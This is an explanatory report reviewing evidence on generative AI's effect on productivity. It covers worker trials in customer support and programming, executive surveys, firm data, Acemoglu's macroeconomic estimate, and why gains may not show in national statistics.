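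Productivity has also grown faster in the United States, but it has done so for decades. Between 1995 and 2025, output per hour rose 88% in the United States (about 2.1% a year) and 30% in the euro area (about 0.9% a year). The United Kingdom has the highest AI adoption of the six European countries, yet its productivity growth has been weak for most of the period since the 2008 financial crisis.

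AI's likely effect is small compared with these long-standing differences. Workers' estimates imply that AI saves 2.3% of all work hours in the United States and an average of 1.4% in the six European countries. Even if people turned every saved hour into output, AI would have put the United States only 0.9% further ahead, which is less than the country has typically gained on the euro area in a single year. National totals therefore can't show whether AI use is speeding up productivity growth.

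Comparing industries within each country is more informative. Davis found no link between exposure to AI and recent productivity growth in the European Union as a whole. When he looked at each major EU country separately, the link was stronger where people used Anthropic's Claude more. Claude usage per working-age person is 3.69 times the world average in the United States, 2.66 times in France and 1.79 times in Germany. Exposed sectors have grown slowly in Germany and Spain, where usage is lower, and the American result fits the European pattern.

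This is better evidence than the American figures alone, because a worldwide boom in software or finance would have raised growth in exposed sectors everywhere. It still depends on a few countries and on the use of one company's product.

Bick and colleagues compared AI adoption by firms with productivity growth in ten industries across 29 European countries, excluding the United Kingdom. They allowed each country and each industry to have its own average growth rate. This let them test whether, for example, productivity in Danish professional services grew unusually fast for Denmark and for professional services if an unusually large share of firms there used AI. Where adoption was 10 percentage points higher, output per worker grew 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points faster each year from 2022 to 2024. The top of that range depends partly on utilities, whose measured productivity is volatile.

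They also ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation for 2015–19, when generative AI could have had no effect. They found no link in those years, so the later link can't be explained by AI-adopting industries having always grown faster. This makes it the most persuasive of the industry studies. For the United States, they compared each industry's growth with its own pre-pandemic trend. By late 2025, industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher had gained about 2.9% more than their past trends implied.

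That number is too large to be the effect of AI alone. If it applied to all 43% of American workers who use AI, AI would have raised national productivity about 12% above its earlier trend. The actual pickup of 0.7 percentage points a year amounts to about 2% over the same period. Something else must be raising productivity in the industries that use AI most, or productivity gains must be leading to adoption. The European data are consistent with the second explanation, because they compare growth up to 2024 with adoption in 2025, and firms that have done well can afford to experiment with AI.

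In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the business association Eurochambres, Colajanni (2026) also found a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity across European countries. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation. European firms were using both before ChatGPT, so a link between AI and productivity in these surveys doesn't necessarily involve generative AI.

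Good management could be part of the explanation. Bick and colleagues cite a 2023 official survey in which 20% of the best-managed tenth of British firms used AI, compared with 2% of the worst-managed tenth. Well-run firms may also have coped better with the disruption after 2020, and a placebo test on the calm years before it would not detect this. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, about nine in ten said AI had not changed productivity at their firms over the previous three years (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, *Firm Data on AI*, 2026).

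## How much does AI raise output for individual workers and firms?

Experiments on individual workers usually find much larger gains than executives see in their firms. In most of these experiments, researchers decide, often by lottery, which people or tasks get AI, so a difference in results is unlikely to reflect the kind of person who chooses to use it.

### Customer support and office tasks

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The assistant ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. The company gave it to agents at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026)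 reports that agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30–34%, while the most experienced gained little.

Trials with early chatbots had similar results. When 444 professionals did writing tasks, those with ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better. Among 758 management consultants, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster when the tasks were within the model's abilities. On a task the researchers had picked because the model handled it badly, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer.

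Cruces and colleagues ran a trial in Argentina in late 2025 that asked 1,174 adults to reply to a boss's email by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. The trial compared participants by education as well as by access to AI, because most workplace studies cover people with similar qualifications. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, both groups improved and the gap fell to 0.14.

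Participants then answered further questions without the assistant. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, so they had not simply handed over the work and learned nothing. Few jobs consist of tasks like these, though. The whole exercise took about 21 minutes, and everything needed to solve the problem was on the screen.

### Why programming trials disagree

Researchers have run more experiments on programming than on any other occupation, and the results conflict. Cui and colleagues combined three trials covering 4,867 developers at large companies. The trials gave some of them early versions of GitHub Copilot, from 2022 and 2023, which suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. The estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points,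 so the true effect could plausibly be between 6% and 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

In a trial in early 2025, by contrast, experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they already knew well (METR 2026). The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

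The results from Cui and colleagues and from METR are compatible. A developer who has worked on a project for years often knows what to change, and can spend more time explaining the job to an AI model and correcting its answer than the model saves. A new employee has more to gain from suggestions. The studies also used different measures. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which a developer can increase by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, while METR measured time.

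METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write and test code with little supervision. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, AI cut the time by 4%, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

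METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI would halve the time for four of them and not affect the rest. AI would save 20% of the total time, but the trial would measure no saving if the developer held back those four tasks.

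METR cut pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second, which may have made the problem worse. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they worked on something else while an agent was running. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tests how much the missing tasks and people could matter. It starts from an overall speed-up of about 6%, which rises to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

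Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 16 estimates from 14 programming studies published between 2022 and 2025. The studies measured different things, so Maier and colleagues converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' $g$:

$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no AI}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average performance and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. The pooled effect was 0.33, which would put the average developer with AI ahead of about 63% of developers without it. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory studies, but only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero.

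A low $g$ can still mean a large gain in output when output varies widely. If developers average two pull requests a week with a standard deviation of three, a 26% increase is only 0.17 standard deviations, so the company result is compatible with gains like those Cui and colleagues found. The difference between laboratories and real projects is harder to dismiss, especially as the studies with the lowest risk of bias had an average $g$ of only 0.08.

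Maier and colleagues also recalculated the average effect as they added each study in order of publication, and found that it had not grown as models improved. This is weak evidence about current AI, because a running average changes slowly and nearly half of the studies tested Copilot.

None of these trials compares people who use the models of late 2026 with people who use no AI, and it would now be hard to find volunteers for one that did. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, instead randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for training AI models. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. On this task, at least, the difference between the two models was larger than the difference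 between having Copilot and not having it in the trials by Cui and colleagues.

### Do workers know how much AI helps them?

Developers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time. Afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. A worker can observe how long a task took with AI but has to guess how long it would have taken without it, and waiting for an answer may feel easier than writing code.

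Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

AI can save a lot of time on a task without raising output by much. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, but would not have bothered with the chart without AI. The gain is what the chart is worth to the project, which may be less than one hour of ordinary work. Surveys that measure only time saved therefore tend to overstate the increase in output.

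The lower figures may be too high as well. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect finished work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply.

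### Code volume and finished software

More recent estimates use records of developers' output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The table shows output after adopting autocomplete and both kinds of agent (those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone) as a multiple of output without these tools.

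| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare a release. Even the 30% increase in releases may overstate the benefit to users. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months.

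The study was observational, and developers may adopt an AI tool just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing comparison developers who were also active on the matching date. They estimate that autocomplete raises commits by about 40%, which is higher than the 26% from the randomised trials but within the margin of error. The finding that the effect shrinks from commits to releases is more reliable than any single estimate, because a burst of activity would have raised releases too.

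GitHub's public projects leave out most software that companies write for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise in proportion. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back more of the code for changes. According to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a November revision of the paper extends the data to August 2026 and covers about 720,000 engineers.

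AI companies report the largest numbers. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If output had risen as much as the amount of code, an engineer would now finish a year's worth of 2024 work in about eight days.

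Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving a personal view, worked out what such figures could mean. The calculation uses an earlier number from Anthropic, that contributors added 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Suppose researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time on coding, AI does not help with the rest of their work, and code output has risen by a factor $M$. In a standard production function (Cobb–Douglas), a researcher's total output then rises by a factor

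$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With half of working time spent on coding, $U = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$. This assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, but AI tends to write more lines for the same function. Developers in METR's first trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and $U$ falls to 2.1.

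AI research also needs computing capacity, and writing code faster does not increase it. Kwa cites an estimate that the pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. The 8-fold increase in code would then make research 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if staff now write many programs that are barely worth having, and larger if AI also helps with planning and analysis.

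For an outside estimate, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyses the test results, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

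Doubling the pace of research would be a very large gain, far above any in the workplace trials but also far below 45. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because it has early access to the best models and its staff build them.

### What executives report

Ordinary firms report much smaller gains. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on productivity in the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

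An executive who answers "no effect" may be overlooking a small one, because few managers could detect a 0.5% change in output per hour among everything else that affects a business over three years. The answers do rule out gains of 15% or 25% across whole firms, because executives would notice gains that large.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, for more detail. On average they thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated the gain that those answers implied:

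$$\text{implied gain} \approx \text{change in revenue due to AI} - \text{change in employment due to AI}$$

For example, if AI raised revenue by 0.5% and cut staff by 0.1%, revenue per worker rose by about 0.6%. The implied gains for 2025 were about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. Executives therefore perceived gains at least twice as large as those implied by their own figures.

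Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind. If an accounts department closes its books in three days instead of five, the firm brings in no extra revenue until the staff use the saved time for something customers pay for. Better service may also take time to attract customers. METR's findings suggest another explanation, that executives overestimate the time saved, as developers do. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because even the implied figure relies on executives' judgement of what AI caused.

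Small gains are unsurprising given how little most of these firms spend. More than 40% invested nothing in AI in 2025. The median firm planned to spend $35,000 in 2026, or about $300 per employee for a firm with the median workforce of 118.

Finance chiefs were more optimistic about 2026, when they expected AI to raise productivity by 3.0%. The gains implied by their revenue and employment forecasts roughly doubled, to more than 2% in finance and highly skilled services. Baslandze and colleagues point out that the same executives have forecast their firms' sales accurately, which is a reason to take the revenue forecasts seriously. But nobody yet has a record of predicting how much of the revenue will come from AI.

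### Is AI the cause of higher productivity in European firms?

*AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4%, based on the accounts of more than 12,000 mostly European firms rather than executives' impressions. This is a one-time difference in the level of productivity, not 4% extra growth every year.

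Well-managed and growing firms are more likely to adopt AI, so Aldasoro and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that predicts whether a firm adopts AI but has no other connection with its productivity. They matched each European firm with American firms on characteristics such as industry and size, and used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI as the instrument.

The estimate is a difference in productivity divided by a difference in AI adoption. Suppose European firms whose American counterparts use AI more are 5 percentage points more likely to use it themselves and 0.2% more productive. If AI adoption is the only reason they are more productive, it must raise productivity by 0.2% ÷ 0.05 = 4%. Good management at a European firm cannot distort this result, because it doesn't affect how many similar American firms use AI.

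The method fails if firms of the same type on both sides of the Atlantic share another trait that raises productivity. For instance, engineering firms with modern software and well-organised data may find AI easy to adopt in both places, and may have become more productive even without it. Matching firms on more characteristics reduces this risk but cannot remove it. The survey also grouped big data analytics with AI, so some of the 4% may not come from generative models.

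The result is more convincing than a comparison of adopters with non-adopters, but less so than a randomised trial. An effect of about 4% for adopting firms is at least plausible beside the American survey, whose average includes many firms that had barely started using AI. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, but Baslandze and colleagues found that extra capital explained only a small part of it, since many firms rent AI through subscriptions and do not record it as investment.

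### What separates large gains from none

Demirer and colleagues put most estimates of AI's productivity gains on individual tasks at 15% to 50%, while most firms report gains of 2% or less. Much of this gap arises because AI speeds up only some tasks and only some workers use it. For example, if AI lets people work 25% faster on certain tasks, those tasks take a fifth less time. If they fill 10% of the working day and 40% of the staff use AI for them, the firm saves 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8% of its hours.

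Gains on the task itself are largest when the work is self-contained and the result is quick to check. A support chat meets both conditions, but a change to a large software project often doesn't, because the model may lack knowledge that the developers have never written down. Newer agents can read a whole project and test their own changes, so the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to how they perform now.

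Inexperienced workers usually gain most from AI, but not when they have to judge whether its advice is good. A support agent can send a suggested reply almost unchanged, whereas an entrepreneur has to choose which suggestions suit the business. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Average profits did not change, because stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost. Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

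How much a whole firm gains from AI depends heavily on finding the right uses. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 start-ups, researchers told some firms how others had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms then found 44% more uses for it, mostly in product development and strategy. They could have bought the same software without the advice, so lack of access to AI had not held them back.

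In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) use job descriptions to trace the productivity gains from AI investment to employees with AI skills whose work builds lasting knowledge of how to run their particular firm. Competitors can buy the same AI model, but they have to develop that knowledge themselves.

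## Why might gains at work not show up in national figures?

AI can bring large gains on individual tasks while national output figures rise only a little. It may speed up too little of the country's work to matter much yet, or workers may not turn the time they save into extra output. Output may also have risen more than the official figures show.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known attempt to add up the gains is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a version of Hulten's theorem. When an activity becomes cheaper to carry out, national TFP rises by roughly the saving multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. For AI this becomes

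$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of work affected} \times \text{labour saving} \times \text{labour's share of cost}$$

The last term is there because AI saves workers' time but not the buildings and equipment they use. Acemoglu took 19.9% of work as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work. He put the labour saving at 27% and labour's share of cost at about 0.535:

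$$0.046 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most about 0.7% over a decade, or less than 0.1% a year. In June 2026 he still expected a similar gain, about 0.55%, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He thinks most studies overstate the gains because they test easy, well-defined tasks. He expects GDP to rise somewhat more than TFP, by 1% to 1.5%.

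Some of these inputs are more out of date than others. The 19.9% comes from exposure ratings made in 2023, before AI agents could complete long tasks unaided, so it is probably too low. The 23% is the weakest number because it comes from a study of image recognition that compared the cost of building a custom system with the wages it would save, whereas a firm can now rent a language model by the month. The 27% is the average of two early experiments, one on writing with ChatGPT (a 40% saving) and the customer support study (14%). The AI models used in those experiments are obsolete, but the average is still close to what workers report.

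Current reports come from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and they used it during 6.3% of all work hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who run the survey, puts the time saved at 2.17% of all work hours, up from 1.41% at the end of 2024.

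These numbers are enough to redo Acemoglu's sum. For every 100 hours worked, people spent 6.3 hours on AI-assisted work that would have taken about 8.5 hours without AI. AI therefore affected about 8.3% of work and saved about 26% of the time on it:

$$0.083 \times 0.26 \times 0.535 \approx 0.012$$

These inputs imply that AI had already raised TFP by a little over 1%, nearly twice what Acemoglu estimated for a decade. The labour saving is almost the same as his, and the difference comes from how much work people now use AI for. If only half of the reported saving is real, the gain is about 0.6%, which is still most of his ten-year total in under four years. His estimate now looks too low, unless workers are failing to turn saved time into output.

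The new total is still small, at about 0.3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release, which is hard to detect in data that statisticians revise by similar amounts. Growth also depends on the increase in time saved, not its level. The share of hours saved rose by 0.36 percentage points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so AI could have added at most about that much to growth in output per hour that year. The share barely changed between the first and second quarters of 2026.

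Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) make the same point with the light bulb in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it spread through workplaces. Once every workplace had one, productivity stayed higher, but the light bulb no longer added to its growth. Earlier information technology's contribution to productivity growth is fading in the same way, and AI has to make up for that loss before it can raise national productivity growth.

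### How can the same method give a much larger answer?

Other economists have applied Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of work, as in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). They conclude that AI could affect about 10% of GDP in the short run and 15% over two decades, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). Using 10% in Acemoglu's calculation, with his other figures unchanged, gives a TFP gain of 1.4%.

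Anthropic also used Hulten's theorem, and estimated that AI could add 1.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 1.8 points to labour productivity growth for ten years. The TFP gain over the decade would be about 17 times Acemoglu's estimate. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to estimate, from 100,000 user conversations, how long each task would have taken with and without AI. The estimated time saving averaged 80%. They then assumed that everyone in the economy would adopt AI for these tasks within ten years, and that the models would not improve.

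The 80% saving is the most doubtful figure. Workers' reports imply a saving of about 26% on the work they use AI for, and Anthropic's estimate leaves out the time people spend checking or correcting the answer after the conversation ends. Claude's guesses at how long software tasks took were only moderately correlated with the recorded times, although developers' own guesses were not much better. When Anthropic (2026) later allowed for tasks that Claude fails to complete, the estimated gain in labour productivity fell from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year.

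Both calculations count savings on existing work but leave out new products and faster scientific research. Baily and colleagues think generative AI could raise growth for longer than the light bulb did, because it prompts further inventions and makes research more efficient. Acemoglu agrees that large gains could come from new kinds of tasks, but says that very large gains from automation alone would need something close to AGI.

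### The parts of a job that AI does not speed up

Suppose AI doubles a worker's speed on tasks that fill 40% of the job. Those tasks now take 20% of the original time and the rest still takes 60%, so the whole job takes 80% as long. Output per hour rises by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 25%, and not by 100%. In general, if AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast, output per hour is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

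The table gives the rise in output per hour for different values.

| Share of work assisted | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 25% | 56% | 67% |
| 80% | 67% | 257% | 400% |

If AI helps with only a tenth of the work, it cannot raise output by more than 11%, even if it does that tenth instantly. Better models therefore raise productivity most when they can help with new tasks, and much less when they speed up tasks that are already quick.

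In practice, AI helps each user mainly with a narrow part of their work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea and found that a single task typically accounted for about 70% of the time a user saved. The largest savings were in problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8%. Ten of the 156 tasks examined took longer with AI, and most of these involved physical coordination or handling customer complaints.

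The remaining work can also grow, as code review has at firms that use coding agents. If the unassisted 60% of the job in the first example takes 10% longer, the gain in output per hour falls from 25% to 16%.

The formula assumes that every job needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If a market researcher who can analyse a survey in an hour runs more surveys instead of attending more meetings, the gain is larger. Anthropic's estimate allows for this kind of adjustment. If AI made 11% of all work five times as fast, Anthropic's method would give a gain of about 19% ($5^{0.11} \approx 1.19$), or roughly 1.8 points of labour productivity growth a year for a decade. With fixed proportions, the same speed-up would raise output per hour by only about 10%, or 0.9 points a year.

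### Do workers turn saved time into output?

Suppose an employee finishes in 38 hours work that used to take her 40. If she spends the last two hours reading the news at her desk, her employer still pays for 40 hours and gets the same output, so measured productivity doesn't change. If she goes home and her employer records 38 hours, measured productivity rises by about 5%. It also rises if she stays and uses the two hours to do more work.

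Suh and Oh tried to find out which of these happens. In their survey, from May and June 2025, 51.8% of Korean workers had used generative AI for work at some point. Their headline figure, a 3.8% cut in working time, covers only the 37.4% of workers who had used it in the previous week. Across the whole workforce the saving was 1.4%, compared with 1.8% in the American survey for the same quarter. About half of the recent users reported little or no change in how long their work took.

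Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved a lot of time were no more likely to report producing more than people who saved none. Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gains mainly as leisure on the job, because many have a fixed amount of work to do and no reason to exceed it.

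The evidence for leisure is too weak to fully support that conclusion. Users' leisure at work rose by 1.3 percentage points of their time, only about a third of the 3.8% they saved. Careless answers would also produce a correlation near zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI, often because they were not yet used to it, and it is hard to know how accurately people can rate their own output on such a scale. The survey is reasonable evidence that some saved time never becomes output, but it can't show how much.

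The American data cannot settle the matter either. Bick and colleagues ask users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The question takes the amount of work as given, so the answers do not show whether people did more of it. The top answer is "more than 4 hours", so the survey cannot distinguish someone who saved five hours from someone who saved 20. The St. Louis Fed's early estimate of a 1.1% productivity gain has the same weakness, because Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, derived it from users' reports that they had saved 5.4% of their hours.

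An easier working day is still a benefit, though GDP doesn't measure it. In the Korean survey, workers who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even after Suh and Oh accounted for changes in output. The benefit may be temporary, since employers who notice the slack can raise targets or leave vacancies unfilled.

### The productivity J-curve

The explanations so far concern output that workers did not produce. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed in 2021 that the statistics also miss some of the output workers did produce. To get much from a new general purpose technology, firms must train staff and redesign how they work. This creates intangible capital, which lasts for years like a building, but national accountants treat most of the spending on it as an everyday expense.

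Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours and normally produce 100 units of output. One year they spend 5 of those hours redesigning their work around AI. In later years the redesign lets them produce one extra unit with the same hours and equipment.

| | Before | Redesign year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 101 |
| Uncounted investment | 0 | 5 | 0 |
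| True output | 100 | 100 | 101 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% in the redesign year, although the staff produce as much as before if the new asset is worth what it cost. It then rises by 6.3%, from 95 to 101, while true productivity rises by only 1%. A graph of measured productivity is roughly J-shaped.

Measured TFP is misleading in the later years for another reason. The extra unit of output comes from the redesigned process, which is a kind of capital. If statisticians counted the process as capital, they would attribute the extra unit to capital deepening. Because they don't, the unit ends up in the residual, and measured TFP is 1% higher than before the redesign even though true TFP has not changed.

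How much growth can this hide? If $\sigma$ is the share of true output that goes into uncounted investment, measured growth in output per hour is roughly

$$g_{\text{measured}} \approx g_{\text{true}} - \Delta\sigma$$

where $\Delta\sigma$ is the change in that share over the year. A high but steady level of uncounted investment does not distort growth at all. To hide one percentage point of growth, American firms would have to increase it by about 1% of GDP, or some $300 billion, and to hide another point the next year they would have to add as much again.

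Typical firms seem unlikely to spend on that scale. The median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend about $300 per employee on AI in 2026. If every dollar came with five dollars of uncounted training and redesign, the uncounted investment would be $1,500 per employee, or about 1% of what an average American worker produces in a year. Building up to that level over three years would hide about 0.3 points of growth a year. Large companies spend far more than the median, so the true figure could be higher, but the J-curve is more likely to be hiding a few tenths of a point of annual growth than a boom.

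The evidence from earlier technologies is compatible with that. Imas reports that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the level of TFP would be 15.9% above the official figure if it counted the intangible capital linked to computers and software. The gap is large, but it built up over decades. They also had to infer the amount of intangible capital from stock market values, a method that would overstate AI's intangible capital if investors are now too optimistic about AI. In his Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson writes that the understatement can last well beyond a decade.

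### Electric motors and computers

Delays of that length have happened before. Steam-powered factories drove their machines through belts and shafts connected to one central engine. Baily and colleagues recount that replacing the engine with an electric motor saved some energy, but the larger gains came when manufacturers gave machines their own motors and laid out factories around the flow of work. This change took decades, as the economic historian Paul David showed in 1990. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. Their share reached about half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

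David used the history of electricity to explain a puzzle about computers. Robert Solow had said in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The productivity gains arrived in the second half of the 1990s, about four decades after companies began buying computers. An economist told Fortune (2026) in July that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that a lag of three to five years for AI would be a sharp break with the past.

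These histories support slow adoption as much as they support the J-curve. A factory owner who had not yet bought motors had no gain for statisticians to miss, whereas in the J-curve firms are already producing something valuable that statisticians don't count.

Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for AI than for electricity. Almost two in five American workers were using generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, and they did not need a new building to use it. But reorganising a company around AI may take as long as reorganising a factory around electricity did, and most firms have barely begun.

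### Prices and quality in services

AI is most useful in services, where output is hard to measure. Statisticians usually estimate a service firm's real output by dividing its revenue by a price index, and Soto and colleagues warn that falling prices can distort the result. Suppose a translation agency sells 1,000 pages at $50 each. With AI, the same staff translate 1,250 pages, and competition pushes the price down to $40. Revenue stays at $50,000. A price index based on the cost of a page falls by 20%, so measured output correctly rises by 25%. An index based on the translators' hourly rate may not fall at all, in which case measured output doesn't change.

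Whether the gain disappears from GDP depends on who buys the service. If an exporter buys the translations, statisticians who miss the price cut underestimate how much translation the exporter used. They then overstate how much value the exporter added, which offsets the error at the agency. The national total is right, but the gain appears in the wrong industry. Only errors in services sold to final customers, such as households, reduce measured GDP. Much of the work AI helps with, including law, consulting and software, is sold to other businesses, so this problem distorts comparisons between industries more than the national figure.

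Changes in quality and variety are harder to capture. Imas describes a Swedish trial in which AI-supported breast screening reduced the number of scan readings by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. A count of screenings would show no increase in output, because each woman still had one. Imas also cites Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. They estimate that readers could eventually gain 25% to 50% in consumer surplus, the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay. GDP records what readers spend, so it would miss most of that benefit.

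Measurement errors can overstate productivity as well as understate it. If a company replaces its support staff with a chatbot that solves fewer problems, and the price index isn't adjusted for the worse service, measured productivity rises too much. Services were also hard to measure before 2022, so mismeasurement can hide a recent acceleration only if it has become worse. Nobody has yet shown that AI has made it much worse across the economy.

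### Can any data refute the J-curve?

In February 2026 two economists discussed the J-curve, though they read the data in opposite ways. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation and wrote that there might or might not be a J-curve, Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson took the strong growth first reported for 2025 as the upward part of the curve. Later data show growth slowing that year, and someone could now call the slowdown the dip. Syverson writes that even persistently slow growth amid wide adoption would not show that AI has no effect. If weak, strong and slowing growth all fit the J-curve, national totals cannot test it.

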